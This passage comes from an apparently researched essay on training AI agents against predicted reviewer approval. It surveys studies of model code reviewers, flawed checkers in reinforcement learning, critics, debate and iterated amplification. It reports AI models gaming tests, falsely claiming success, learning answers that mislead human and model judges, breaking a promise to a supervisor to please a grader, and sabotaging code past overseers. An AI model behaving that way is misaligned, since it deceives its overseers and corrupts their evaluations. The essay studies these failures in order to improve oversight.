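| Circuit designs | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Circuit designs | GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Circuit designs | Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |

Most of these models miss few bugs, and they differ mainly in how much correct code they reject. Eleven of Mahmud's 12 models missed at most 3.5% of bugs. Newer models reject fewer correct programs. Better labels explain only part of that improvement, since Farrag's models rejected 14.9% of correct programs even with the original labels and scoring.

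False alarms matter because flawed work is rare. In the example of 5,000 daily changes, 100 have serious flaws. At Claude Haiku 5.5's rates, a reviewer model would flag about 96 of those and 88 sound changes, together more than three times as many as the engineers can read. At GPT-4.1's rates, it would flag nearly 2,900 sound changes. Product code is much harder to judge than a short function or a single circuit module, so error rates there could be considerably higher.

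When a model correctly rejects faulty code, it can usually identify the defect. In Farrag's assessment, which used other models as judges, 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections pointed to the planted defect, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. In Mahmud's audit, 94% of explanations identified the real defect. But a model that rejects a lot of code will catch some bugs by luck. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, rejecting 74% of the buggy circuits but explaining only 41% of them correctly.

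Mahmud also found that planted bugs are easier to catch than real ones. On 42 circuits with both kinds, the models missed 28 of 504 chances to catch a real bug, made by another language model while writing code, and 9 of 504 chances to catch a planted one. Asking the same model five times did not help. All five answers were the same in 93–94% of cases, so most of the errors were systematic.

Asking for the reasoning before the verdict did help some models. Mahmud had asked for a verdict followed by a reason, and in 15 responses the model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma 4, for example, declared a circuit correct and then worked out that it computed a different logical function from the one requested. When Mahmud reversed the order, all 15 verdicts were right, and GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Telling models to trace the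 logic carefully did not help if they still had to give the verdict first.

This is a simple case of a model failing to report something it was able to work out. It suggests that an approval predictor that outputs a single probability without intermediate reasoning may miss flaws the same underlying model could find.

### Objections that people could check

Farrag's study also contains the best evidence that models can find flaws their human labellers missed. The original labels had serious problems. For one of the three benchmarks, the released code defined the tests but never ran them. After auditing the labels, Farrag examined all 135 programs that were labelled correct but that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. Thirty-eight were already known to be defective, and a search for inputs that broke the others exposed 39 more. In 29 of those 39 cases,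 a model that rejected the program had named the defect. Many of these defects were obscure, and 22 of the 39 programs failed only at the limits of the numbers that a computer can store.

So a capable model does not have to share its labellers' blind spots. However, these models were answering a question about correctness, and nobody had trained them to predict the benchmark's verdicts. The study does not show that they would still have raised the objections after such training.

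The evidence is also limited to flaws that people can confirm. Farrag confirmed each defect by running the program on an input the requirement allowed and observing a wrong result. Without that check, an accurate objection looks the same as an invented one, and both count as false alarms. Correcting the labels reduced the false-alarm rate from 10.6% to 3.7%. Another 29 of the 135 programs remained ambiguous because the requirement did not settle what they should do. The search also concentrated on programs that models had rejected, so the accepted programs could still contain flaws that both people and models overlooked.

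When nobody can test or follow the work, there may be no way to tell accurate objections from inaccurate ones. A company could easily make this problem worse by training its model to raise fewer false alarms. If it had used the benchmark's labels for this training, it would have penalised the model for reporting any of the 29 defects that the models correctly named.

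## Screening work that was made to win approval

Premise 4 of the objection is that work beyond human ability contains more of the flaws that reviewers miss. Whether this is true depends partly on whether the predictor's score influenced the work. A company can filter finished work, discarding whatever scores too low. It can have an agent produce many versions of each artifact and select the one with the highest score. Or it can train the agent on the scores to make it more likely to produce high-scoring work. Optimisation pressure is the degree to which selection or training has pushed work towards a high score from its judge. Filtering applies little pressure, while training can apply a great deal.

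### A filter on finished designs

Suppose 1,000 designs include 100 with flaws reviewers can see and 50 with flaws they cannot. The designers did not consider the predictor in their work. The predictor removes 90% of the designs with visible flaws and no others.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sound designs | 850 | 850 |
| Designs with a visible flaw | 100 | 10 |
| Designs with an invisible flaw | 50 | 50 |
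| Total | 1,000 | 910 |
| Flawed share of all designs | 15% | 6.6% |
| Invisible share of the flawed designs | 33% | 83% |

The filter more than halves the flawed share without rejecting any sound designs or introducing new flaws, so anyone who would otherwise have used all 1,000 designs is better off. The share of flaws that are invisible rises to 83% only because the filter removed visible flaws, so the increase doesn't mean the filter did harm.

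However, reviewers would overestimate how much the filter helped. If they examined every design, they would find flaws in 10% before the filter and 1.1% after it, a ninefold improvement, while the true share of flawed designs fell by a factor of only 2.3. A company that relies on what its reviewers find will trust its agents too much. More filtering of the same kind would not help much, because even if it removed every design with a visible flaw, 50 of the remaining 900 designs (5.6%) would still be flawed.

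The benefit also depends on how many of the flaws are visible. With 50 visible flaws and 100 invisible ones, the same filter would reduce the flawed share only from 15% to 11%.

A filter also lets through more flawed work if agents can try again. Suppose an agent rewrites each rejected design without fixing its flaw, and each new version has an independent 10% chance of passing. Then about 65% of the flawed designs will pass within ten rewrites.

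### More capable agents

A judge might miss a larger share of the flaws in work from better agents, even if nobody trains those agents against it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers. In one of those studies, a checker that had no reference answers approved 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% of those from a stronger one. The same checker also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

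A stronger generator also makes fewer mistakes, which can outweigh this. At those rates, undetected errors fall if the stronger generator's overall error rate is less than about 39% of the weaker one's. For example, if wrong answers fall from 40% to 10%, undetected errors fall from 12.8 to 8.3 per hundred answers. If wrong answers fall only to 20%, undetected errors rise to 16.6.

The evidence supports premise 4 as a claim about the share of flaws that reviewers miss, but the number of missed flaws could rise or fall. People tend to give better agents harder tasks, which keeps the error rate up. Bowkis and colleagues note that misleading behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

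### Choosing the best of many

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can do more damage than filtering, depending on how flaws affect the score. Suppose an agent produces many candidates for each task and, as before, 85% are sound, 10% have a visible flaw and 5% have an invisible one. If invisible flaws don't affect the score, the chosen design is flawed 5.6% of the time, the same rate as with a filter that removes every visibly flawed design.

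But leaving out an awkward case can make a design shorter and easier to follow, and so raise its score. Suppose that 10% of sound designs and 30% of designs with an invisible flaw get the top score, while designs with a visible flaw never do. In every hundred candidates, an average of 8.5 sound designs and 1.5 flawed ones will get the top score. With 50 candidates per task, at least one will almost certainly get it, and the chosen design will have an invisible flaw about 15% of the time. Without screening, the company would get flawed designs just as often, but some of the flaws would be visible.

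If only 3% of designs with an invisible flaw reached the top, selection would cut the share of flawed designs to about 1.7%. A company therefore needs to know how accurate its predictor is among the highest-scoring designs. The predictor's accuracy on ordinary work may be a poor guide, since few ordinary designs score that high.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues of systems that keep generating programs until one passes its tests. Tests that approve bad programs limit the accuracy of such a system, and using more computing to make more attempts cannot raise that limit.

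### Training on the score

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) uses an analogy to explain how filtering differs from training. Bob wants to find a French speaker, so he asks passers-by to translate a phrase into French. The first person who succeeds probably speaks the language. Then Bob puts up a poster offering a million pounds for a translation of the phrase. Now anyone can look it up before reaching him, and the winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by. According to the post, a filter may still achieve little if good candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of AI models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned.

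Training can have a similar effect even if the agent does not know the test in advance. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task several times, a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge mistakenly approves a flawed attempt, training makes that flaw more common.

The effect of such mistakes depends on how they are distributed. Let ρ⁺ be the share of flawed work that the judge approves and ρ⁻ the share of sound work that it rejects. If the judge's errors depend on nothing except whether the work is sound, the average reward for sound work exceeds that for flawed work by

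J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

As long as J is positive, training pushes the agent towards sound work, though more slowly than it would with a perfect judge. Engineers who approve 94% of sound changes and 20% of flawed ones have a J of 0.74. If they instead approve 80% of flawed changes, J falls to 0.14.

An average J can hide a serious problem with one kind of flaw. If reviewers approve work with that flaw as often as sound work, J for that flaw is zero and training doesn't discourage it. If they approve the flawed work more often, J is negative and training encourages the flaw.

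Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly just slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested systematic errors by building faults into a checker for long sums. When the checker consistently rejected certain correct answers, the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. False approvals were far more damaging. Gupta and Joshi report that models in these experiments reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with a perfect checker, 64.3% with one kind of false approval and 0.6% with another.

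A checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse even when false approvals were very rare at the start, because the model learned to produce outputs that the checker wrongly approved. Replacing the checker with a perfect one every tenth training step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required doing so every second step.

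### Which flaw spreads first

An agent can learn to exploit a judge's error only if it makes the relevant mistake often enough for training to reward it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore predicted that the first error to spread would be the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = (how often the agent produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it).

A small language model was trained on mathematics problems in 36 main runs, using seven model judges. In 12 runs, the model learned to exploit an error, and the first error it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That error also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those 12 runs.

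The most urgent flaw for a company may therefore be a common one, even if reviewers miss a rarer flaw more often. Suppose an agent forgets to check a number's range in 2% of changes and writes passwords to a log in 0.1%. At the detection rates in the planted-flaw experiments, reviewers would approve 79% of the changes with the missing range check and 97% of those with the logged passwords. About 1.6% of all changes would then be approved with a missing range check and about 0.1% with logged passwords, so training would probably spread the missing range check first.

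All 12 cases of exploitation involved hard problems. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so an approval counts for more when it is rare. In a group of eight attempts, if the judge approves a share q, each approved attempt gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The weight is about 2.5 if the judge approves one attempt out of eight, and 0.35 if it approves seven. A mistaken approval therefore has seven times as much influence when the judge rejects the other seven attempts as when it approves six of them. This is a reason to expect mistaken approvals to cause more trouble on problems that an agent can rarely solve honestly.

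Lyu and colleagues had to make the errors common by adding examples of them to the model's earlier training. In control runs without those examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

Zhang studied errors that occur naturally and found much less harm. He trained small models to write programs, rewarding some for passing a few original tests per task and others for passing about a hundred extra tests instead. More wrong programs passed the original tests, and using those tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. Of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, nearly half were actually wrong. Their share didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same errors. Apparently, training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to exploit the tests.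 The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so the results might differ with larger models or longer training.

### Training on a model of the judge

An approval predictor adds a second source of error, because it can misjudge work that the reviewers would judge correctly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a close analogue in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a capable language model in place of the reviewers and trained smaller models to predict its scores. They then trained other models to write answers that these predictors would score highly.

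Some of the small judges scored answers immediately, while others learned from the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores and reasoned before scoring. Once trained, the two kinds agreed with the reference judge about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they had very different effects when used to train other models. When the small judge scored immediately, its scores for the model's answers kept rising while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. When it reasoned first, both judges' scores rose, but the model had learned to produce answers that fooled them both. One small model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so its answers also fooled a judge that had played no part in the training.

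This is worrying for approval prediction because a better predictor could make the failure harder to notice. If an agent exploits errors that only the predictor makes, people who check a sample of its work will see that something is wrong. But if the predictor faithfully copies the reviewers' judgments, the agent may learn to exploit errors that the reviewers also make, and the sample will look fine to them. In this experiment, however, the researchers saw through the answers when they read them, so an answer that fools a model judge will not necessarily fool a person.

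### When people are the judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human judges. The researchers compared models on two tasks before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward model's scores.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in such work had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. During training, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available, to imitate how people check code.

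| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that wrong answers became more convincing. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests that the judges wrote.

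Later work casts serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage. The model that answered the questions received only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. That model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the only way left to raise its reward was to make its answers sound correct.

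Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general chatbot preferences, but with a newer model, and gave both sides the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study or the other reading experiment. They found that the programming setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this mattered.

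In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original team argued that people with little time cannot check a long text, so a judge without the passage is realistic. That is a fair reason to withhold the passage from the judge, but not from the model that answers. A superhuman agent could usually find the right answer even when its reviewers could not check it. Neither version of the experiment tests that combination, because the model and the judge both lacked the passage in the original and both had it in the corrected version.

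Other work suggests that training on human feedback can still favour misleading answers. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and training then increases agreement even where the user is wrong. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating after such training, but misleading language also increased. Approval and accuracy seem more likely to rise together when the judge can recognise accurate work and the model can produce it.

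### Models that side with their grader

So far, the agents have had to find a judge's errors by chance during training. A more capable agent might form beliefs about what its judge rewards and act on them in new situations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training.

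Ordinary behaviour cannot settle the question, because the grader that scores a model in training usually rewards what its developer wants. So the researchers trained two further versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents. One version learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both versions a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but breaking the promise would let them finish.

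The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the early copy were 40% and 24%. The gap widened similarly in a second test of honesty.

The researchers also taught the copies opposing preferences about harmless matters of coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, later copies sided with the grader more on average, though the increase was small or uncertain on some. The method worked well on most models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular party. But on three of four evaluations, it did not show that a model trained to please users favored them over the grader. Højmark and colleagues think they had trained that model too weakly.

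An agent that works this way could be a problem for approval prediction even if training had never rewarded a particular flaw. If it believed that reviewers ignore a certain kind of error, it might not try to avoid that error. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because the models read documents that plainly described what the grader wanted, and working out what reviewers will miss is harder.

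### Are machine errors harder to spot?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in machine-made research to be harder to find than errors in human research, but they argue for these reasons without measuring them. One reason is optimisation pressure. The training experiments support it only when the judge makes systematic errors and the agent produces work that benefits from them. When both the judge and the agent had the information they needed, training for approval made the answers more accurate.

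Another reason is that agents make unfamiliar mistakes, like the file name that gave a test away. But these mistakes can become familiar. In the experiment with the password in the log, one sentence of instruction raised detection from 3% to 46%. A company that learns of a typical machine error can warn its reviewers or write a tool to find it. This reason will remain strong only if new agents keep making new kinds of mistakes, or if nobody discovers the old ones.

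Machine-made research may also be more correlated, because the agents share training data and methods. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate an AI system is safe but rest on the same unproven assumption. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten instead depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all are wrong is at least 5%. Human research can have the same problem, as the long acceptance of the aether shows, but a field with many independent groups is more likely to question a shared assumption.

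In code, correlation can make errors easier to find. If 5% of an agent's changes contain the same flaw, a random sample of fifty has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If a reviewer recognises the flaw, the company can search the other changes for it. A flaw in 0.1% of changes has only a 5% chance of appearing in the sample. The advantage disappears if the reviewer can't recognise the flaw, which may well happen with a shared assumption in research.

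The volume of work is another reason. Reviewers of open-source AI projects leave fewer comments per line than they did before coding agents, although the firm that doubled its output saw no increase in repairs. An approval predictor can check all of the work equally thoroughly, but hurried reviews would give it poor training labels.

The last reason is that some advanced work may rest on arguments people cannot follow. This is the hardest reason to test, because nobody can plant errors in work that nobody understands. It doesn't apply equally to all advanced work. A program can check a formal proof that no person understands, but there may be no such check for the claim that an AI system will behave safely in a new situation.

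### People write for reviewers too

One could object that none of this is unique to machines, since programmers learn what their colleagues complain about and scientists know what journals tend to publish. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors too.

The difference is large, but mostly one of degree. A person may receive a few hundred verdicts in a year, while Lyu and colleagues scored 76,800 answers in each of their short training runs. People also usually have reasons other than approval to get their work right. A programmer may have to repair a faulty change at night, and a scientist may lose years by building on a false result. An agent trained only on predicted approval has no comparable incentive, though its developer could create one by also rewarding it for what happens after release.

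A record of human-written work could mislead a predictor about work by agents. When people write code, thorough tests and a careful explanation take effort, so they suggest the author also took care over the parts a reviewer cannot easily check. An agent can produce both with almost no effort, and training on approval will encourage it to do so whether or not the code works.

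## Predicting the judgement of better-equipped reviewers

An approval predictor estimates how reviewers would judge an artifact under the conditions in its training record. A company could train it on verdicts from reviewers with more time or better tools, instead of verdicts from hurried readings. The predictor would still predict approval for work whose flaws those reviewers miss, but they would miss fewer flaws.

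*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives a small example of a bug that better-equipped reviewers would catch. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. Its solution checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". This works for ordinary requests, but the path /safedir_old/keys.txt also starts with "/safedir", so the function will open files in that directory too.

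An engineer who glances at this function will probably approve it. Given a week, which is far more time than the function needs, the same engineer would try some odd paths and find the hole. If a machine-written comment describes the hole, the engineer can confirm it in a minute. In the earlier notation, these are three values of a(x, r, c) with the same artifact x and reviewer r but different conditions c.

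The choice of which reviewers' verdict to predict can decide whether a predictor can catch a flaw at all. Suppose that, as with flaw C, engineers at a glance object to faulty path checks no more often than to sound work. No threshold on their predicted verdict can then catch the faulty checks. If engineers with more time object to them 70% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 on a perfect prediction of those engineers' verdict will catch every one.

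### Approval upon reflection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes such an agent as picking the action that its human operator would consider best "upon reflection", whereas a goal-directed agent picks whatever action best achieves a fixed goal. Christiano accepted that an approval-directed agent can do only what looks good to both the operator and the agent. He therefore wanted the operator's judgement to improve along with the agent's abilities, partly with help from other agents.

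Judgements made "upon reflection" are hard to turn into training data. A company has records of what engineers decided after five minutes, but hardly any of what they would have decided after a week. A predictor trained on the quick verdicts fits them equally well whether it predicts that a week's study would expose the path bug or nothing. As in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the training answers do not distinguish between the two predictions.

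Verdicts from better-equipped reviewers take a lot of time to collect. In a thousand hours of work, engineers can complete 12,000 five-minute reviews or 25 week-long ones. If one change in fifty has a certain flaw, there is a 60% chance that none of the 25 changes reviewed for a week has it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to reduce the need for slow judgements by combining a few of them with many quick ones. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 volunteers on how likely various statements were to be true. Some statements called for rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others were claims by American politicians, which the volunteers could look up online. For each estimation question, volunteers had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another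 minute to revise it and then three more minutes. For each political claim, they had up to eight minutes in total.

The researchers then hid 97% of the slow judgements from several learning algorithms and tested how well the algorithms predicted slow judgements. They scored the predictions by average squared error, so lower is better. On the estimation questions, always predicting 50% scored 0.138, and the two best algorithms scored 0.112 and 0.114. When trained on all the slow judgements, the same two scored 0.102 and 0.098.

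Both algorithms used the answers that people had given and ignored the wording of the questions, so they would have little basis for predictions about a question that nobody had answered, which is the normal situation for an approval predictor. The team also tried a "clairvoyant" predictor that was given the right answers and predicted that everybody would give them with full confidence. It scored 0.216, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people often remained unsure even after they had had time to think.

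Evans and colleagues considered their dataset a failure. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, and there were too few questions for the algorithms to learn from the wording. A current language model would extract far more information from the wording. However, the slow judgements took only minutes, so even a good result would have been little evidence that algorithms can predict judgements reached after a week of study.

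### Building a long deliberation from short ones

Another way to predict a week's study is to divide it into short steps that people can actually carry out. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their version iterated amplification. It repeats a cycle:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers.
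2. A second model, the "human predictor", learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.
3. The human predictor and copies of the first model answer many more questions in the same way, without the person.
4. The first model learns to give the combined answers directly, and the cycle starts again with this better model.

If each question splits into six, three rounds of splitting produce 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 pieces. At ten minutes each, they take about 43 hours, a week's study that no single person had to do alone. The human predictor resembles an approval predictor, except that it copies small steps that people actually took. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, a research organisation that worked with Evans, describes the training step as predicting "increasingly amplified" human judgements.

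Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five computational problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems in place of a person. The experiment shows that the cycle can work when somebody knows how to divide the problem, but not whether engineers could divide the review of a large change this way.

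### Three kinds of help with one bug

**A machine-written critique** means the reviewer doesn't have to search for the flaw. The critic model reads the task and the function, quotes the line with the check, and explains what is wrong with it. In the example by McAleese and colleagues, according to the comment, directories with similar names will pass the check, and so will symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to a file elsewhere. The reviewer tries /safedir_old/keys.txt, sees that the file opens, and rejects the function.

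This works only if the critic notices the flaw and the reviewer can confirm it. A correct critique can also be incomplete. The comment's suggested repair compares whole directory names, which closes the first hole but not the second, unless the program also follows each link to its real destination. A reviewer who retests only the path that failed might approve a repaired function that is still unsafe.

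**Debate** adds an opponent, so one model is rewarded if the judge approves the function and the other if the judge rejects it. The defender claims that the function opens nothing outside /safedir. The opponent replies that it opens /safedir_old/keys.txt. The defender might answer that the program resolves the full path first, which blocks attempts to climb out of the directory. The opponent points out that /safedir_old/keys.txt is already a full path and starts with the eight characters that the check looks for. The judge can settle the dispute by comparing those eight characters, without understanding the rest of the program.

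Debate could also expose the incomplete repair, because the opponent gains by mentioning the links. But the opponent has to find the hole, and the dispute has to end in a question the judge can answer correctly.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed **recursive reward modelling**, which trains helpers for parts of the question. People first train a model on a task they can judge, using a reward model trained on their verdicts. The trained model then helps them judge a harder task, and so on. Here, one helper could learn to propose paths that break a check, which reviewers can easily judge by running the function on each path. Another could learn to trace where links lead. The engineer uses the first helper to check whether any outside path gets through and the second to check whether links are safe, then combines the results into a verdict.

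The weak point is how the review is divided into questions. An engineer who asks only whether the function blocks attempts to climb out of the directory will get a correct "yes" and approve the function, even if it has other flaws.

### Experiments with critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI experiment that used summaries instead of code. People wrote some summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, and other people listed everything wrong with each summary. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they had eight comments from a language model.

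With help, people made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, up from 0.62 without it. The share of criticisms that the summaries' writers judged valid was similar, at 71% with help and 73% without. People with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model could also detect that some answers were flawed without being able to explain why, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

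Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on programs written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs, so that the flaws would be known, and to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review.

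CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes, rather than planted bugs, people preferred machine-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those without it. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

The team also looked for mistaken approvals by running the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic raised a problem, people who saw its comment substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic raised a problem.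 Still, a company could use a critic this way to find and correct mistaken approvals before training a predictor.

Critics trained only on ratings of comments on unaltered code did much worse in automated evaluations than critics whose training included code with planted bugs, probably because people disagreed more about which comments were good when they had no known bug to look for. The method therefore relied on people to create some ground truth, but only for the training examples.

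These models are now far out of date. In Farrag's 2026 tests, newer models that correctly rejected a program nearly always identified the planted defect. However, both experiments used short pieces of code. A bug that depends on forty files is harder to describe in a comment and for the reviewer to confirm.

### Experiments with debate

Most evidence on debate comes from questions with known answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two language models that had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

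| Help for the judge | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of optimisation pressure by having the models write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. As the arguments became more persuasive, model judges became more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with one adviser. Selecting for approval can therefore make the same kind of judge more or less accurate, depending on whether an opponent has the means and the incentive to expose a false argument.

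The result may not carry over to work that the judge can see but cannot follow. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. It also beat the judge's unaided answers when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability, debate had a small advantage or none over unaided answers.

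Code review can involve both kinds of gap. A reviewer who has opened only three of forty files lacks information, and a debater can supply the relevant lines. There is much weaker evidence that debate helps a reviewer who has read everything but cannot follow the algorithm. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges did poorly partly because developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates.

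They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges then believed the adviser just as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. An engineer who relies on an agent's own explanation of its code is in that position too.

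Debate assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues it was, and the advantage grew as the models became more persuasive. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own view, language models were equally persuasive whether they argued for a truth or a falsehood. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people already confident of the truth. This offers little protection on hard questions, since 45% of the answers people initially held with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People in the 2026 study talked with a persuader rather than judging a debate, so the results mainly show what an opposing debater would need to correct.

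### Oversight across a growing gap in ability

All these methods use machines to help a weaker judge, so their value depends on how quickly they fail as the system under review gets further ahead of the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured ability in Elo points, a chess scale on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, as a rough measure of its general ability. They then had models play four games, each between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat the oversight, and fitted curves to the results.

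They estimate that, with a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in a game about sabotaged code. If the debate judge chooses between two answers, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues on which they modelled theirs, guessing at random would do almost as well, at 50%.

In the code game, one model altered a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer on an input the model chose, and the overseer had to notice the alteration. More capable saboteurs won more often, mainly because more of their alterations worked. Among alterations that worked, those by more capable models were no harder to detect. Even the strongest saboteurs won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, so the estimate of 10% seems to depend on extending the trend to stronger models. The game also concerns deliberate sabotage, whereas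 most flaws an approval predictor has to catch are mistakes.

Engels and colleagues consider closing a large capability gap in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Smaller gaps make each stage more reliable, but every stage has to succeed. If four stages each independently succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed about 66% of the time.

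### Where the predictor fits in

Critiques and debates improve individual verdicts but take up people's time. A predictor can cover thousands of artifacts, though it is only as good as the verdicts it learns from. A company can combine these methods in two ways.

The company can use the better method to produce training labels. Engineers review a sample of changes with the help of a critic or a debate, and the predictor learns to predict their verdicts. These verdicts cost more, but the company may need fewer of them. In the earlier example, unassisted reviewers objected to a flaw 9% of the time and to sound work 5% of the time, so it took about 200 verdicts on flawed changes to tell the two apart. If engineers with a critic object to the flaw 60% of the time, ten verdicts on flawed changes will include about six objections, while ten on sound changes would usually include none or one. If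 one change in 500 has the flaw, collecting ten verdicts on flawed changes takes about 5,000 assisted reviews, compared with 100,000 unassisted reviews to collect 200.

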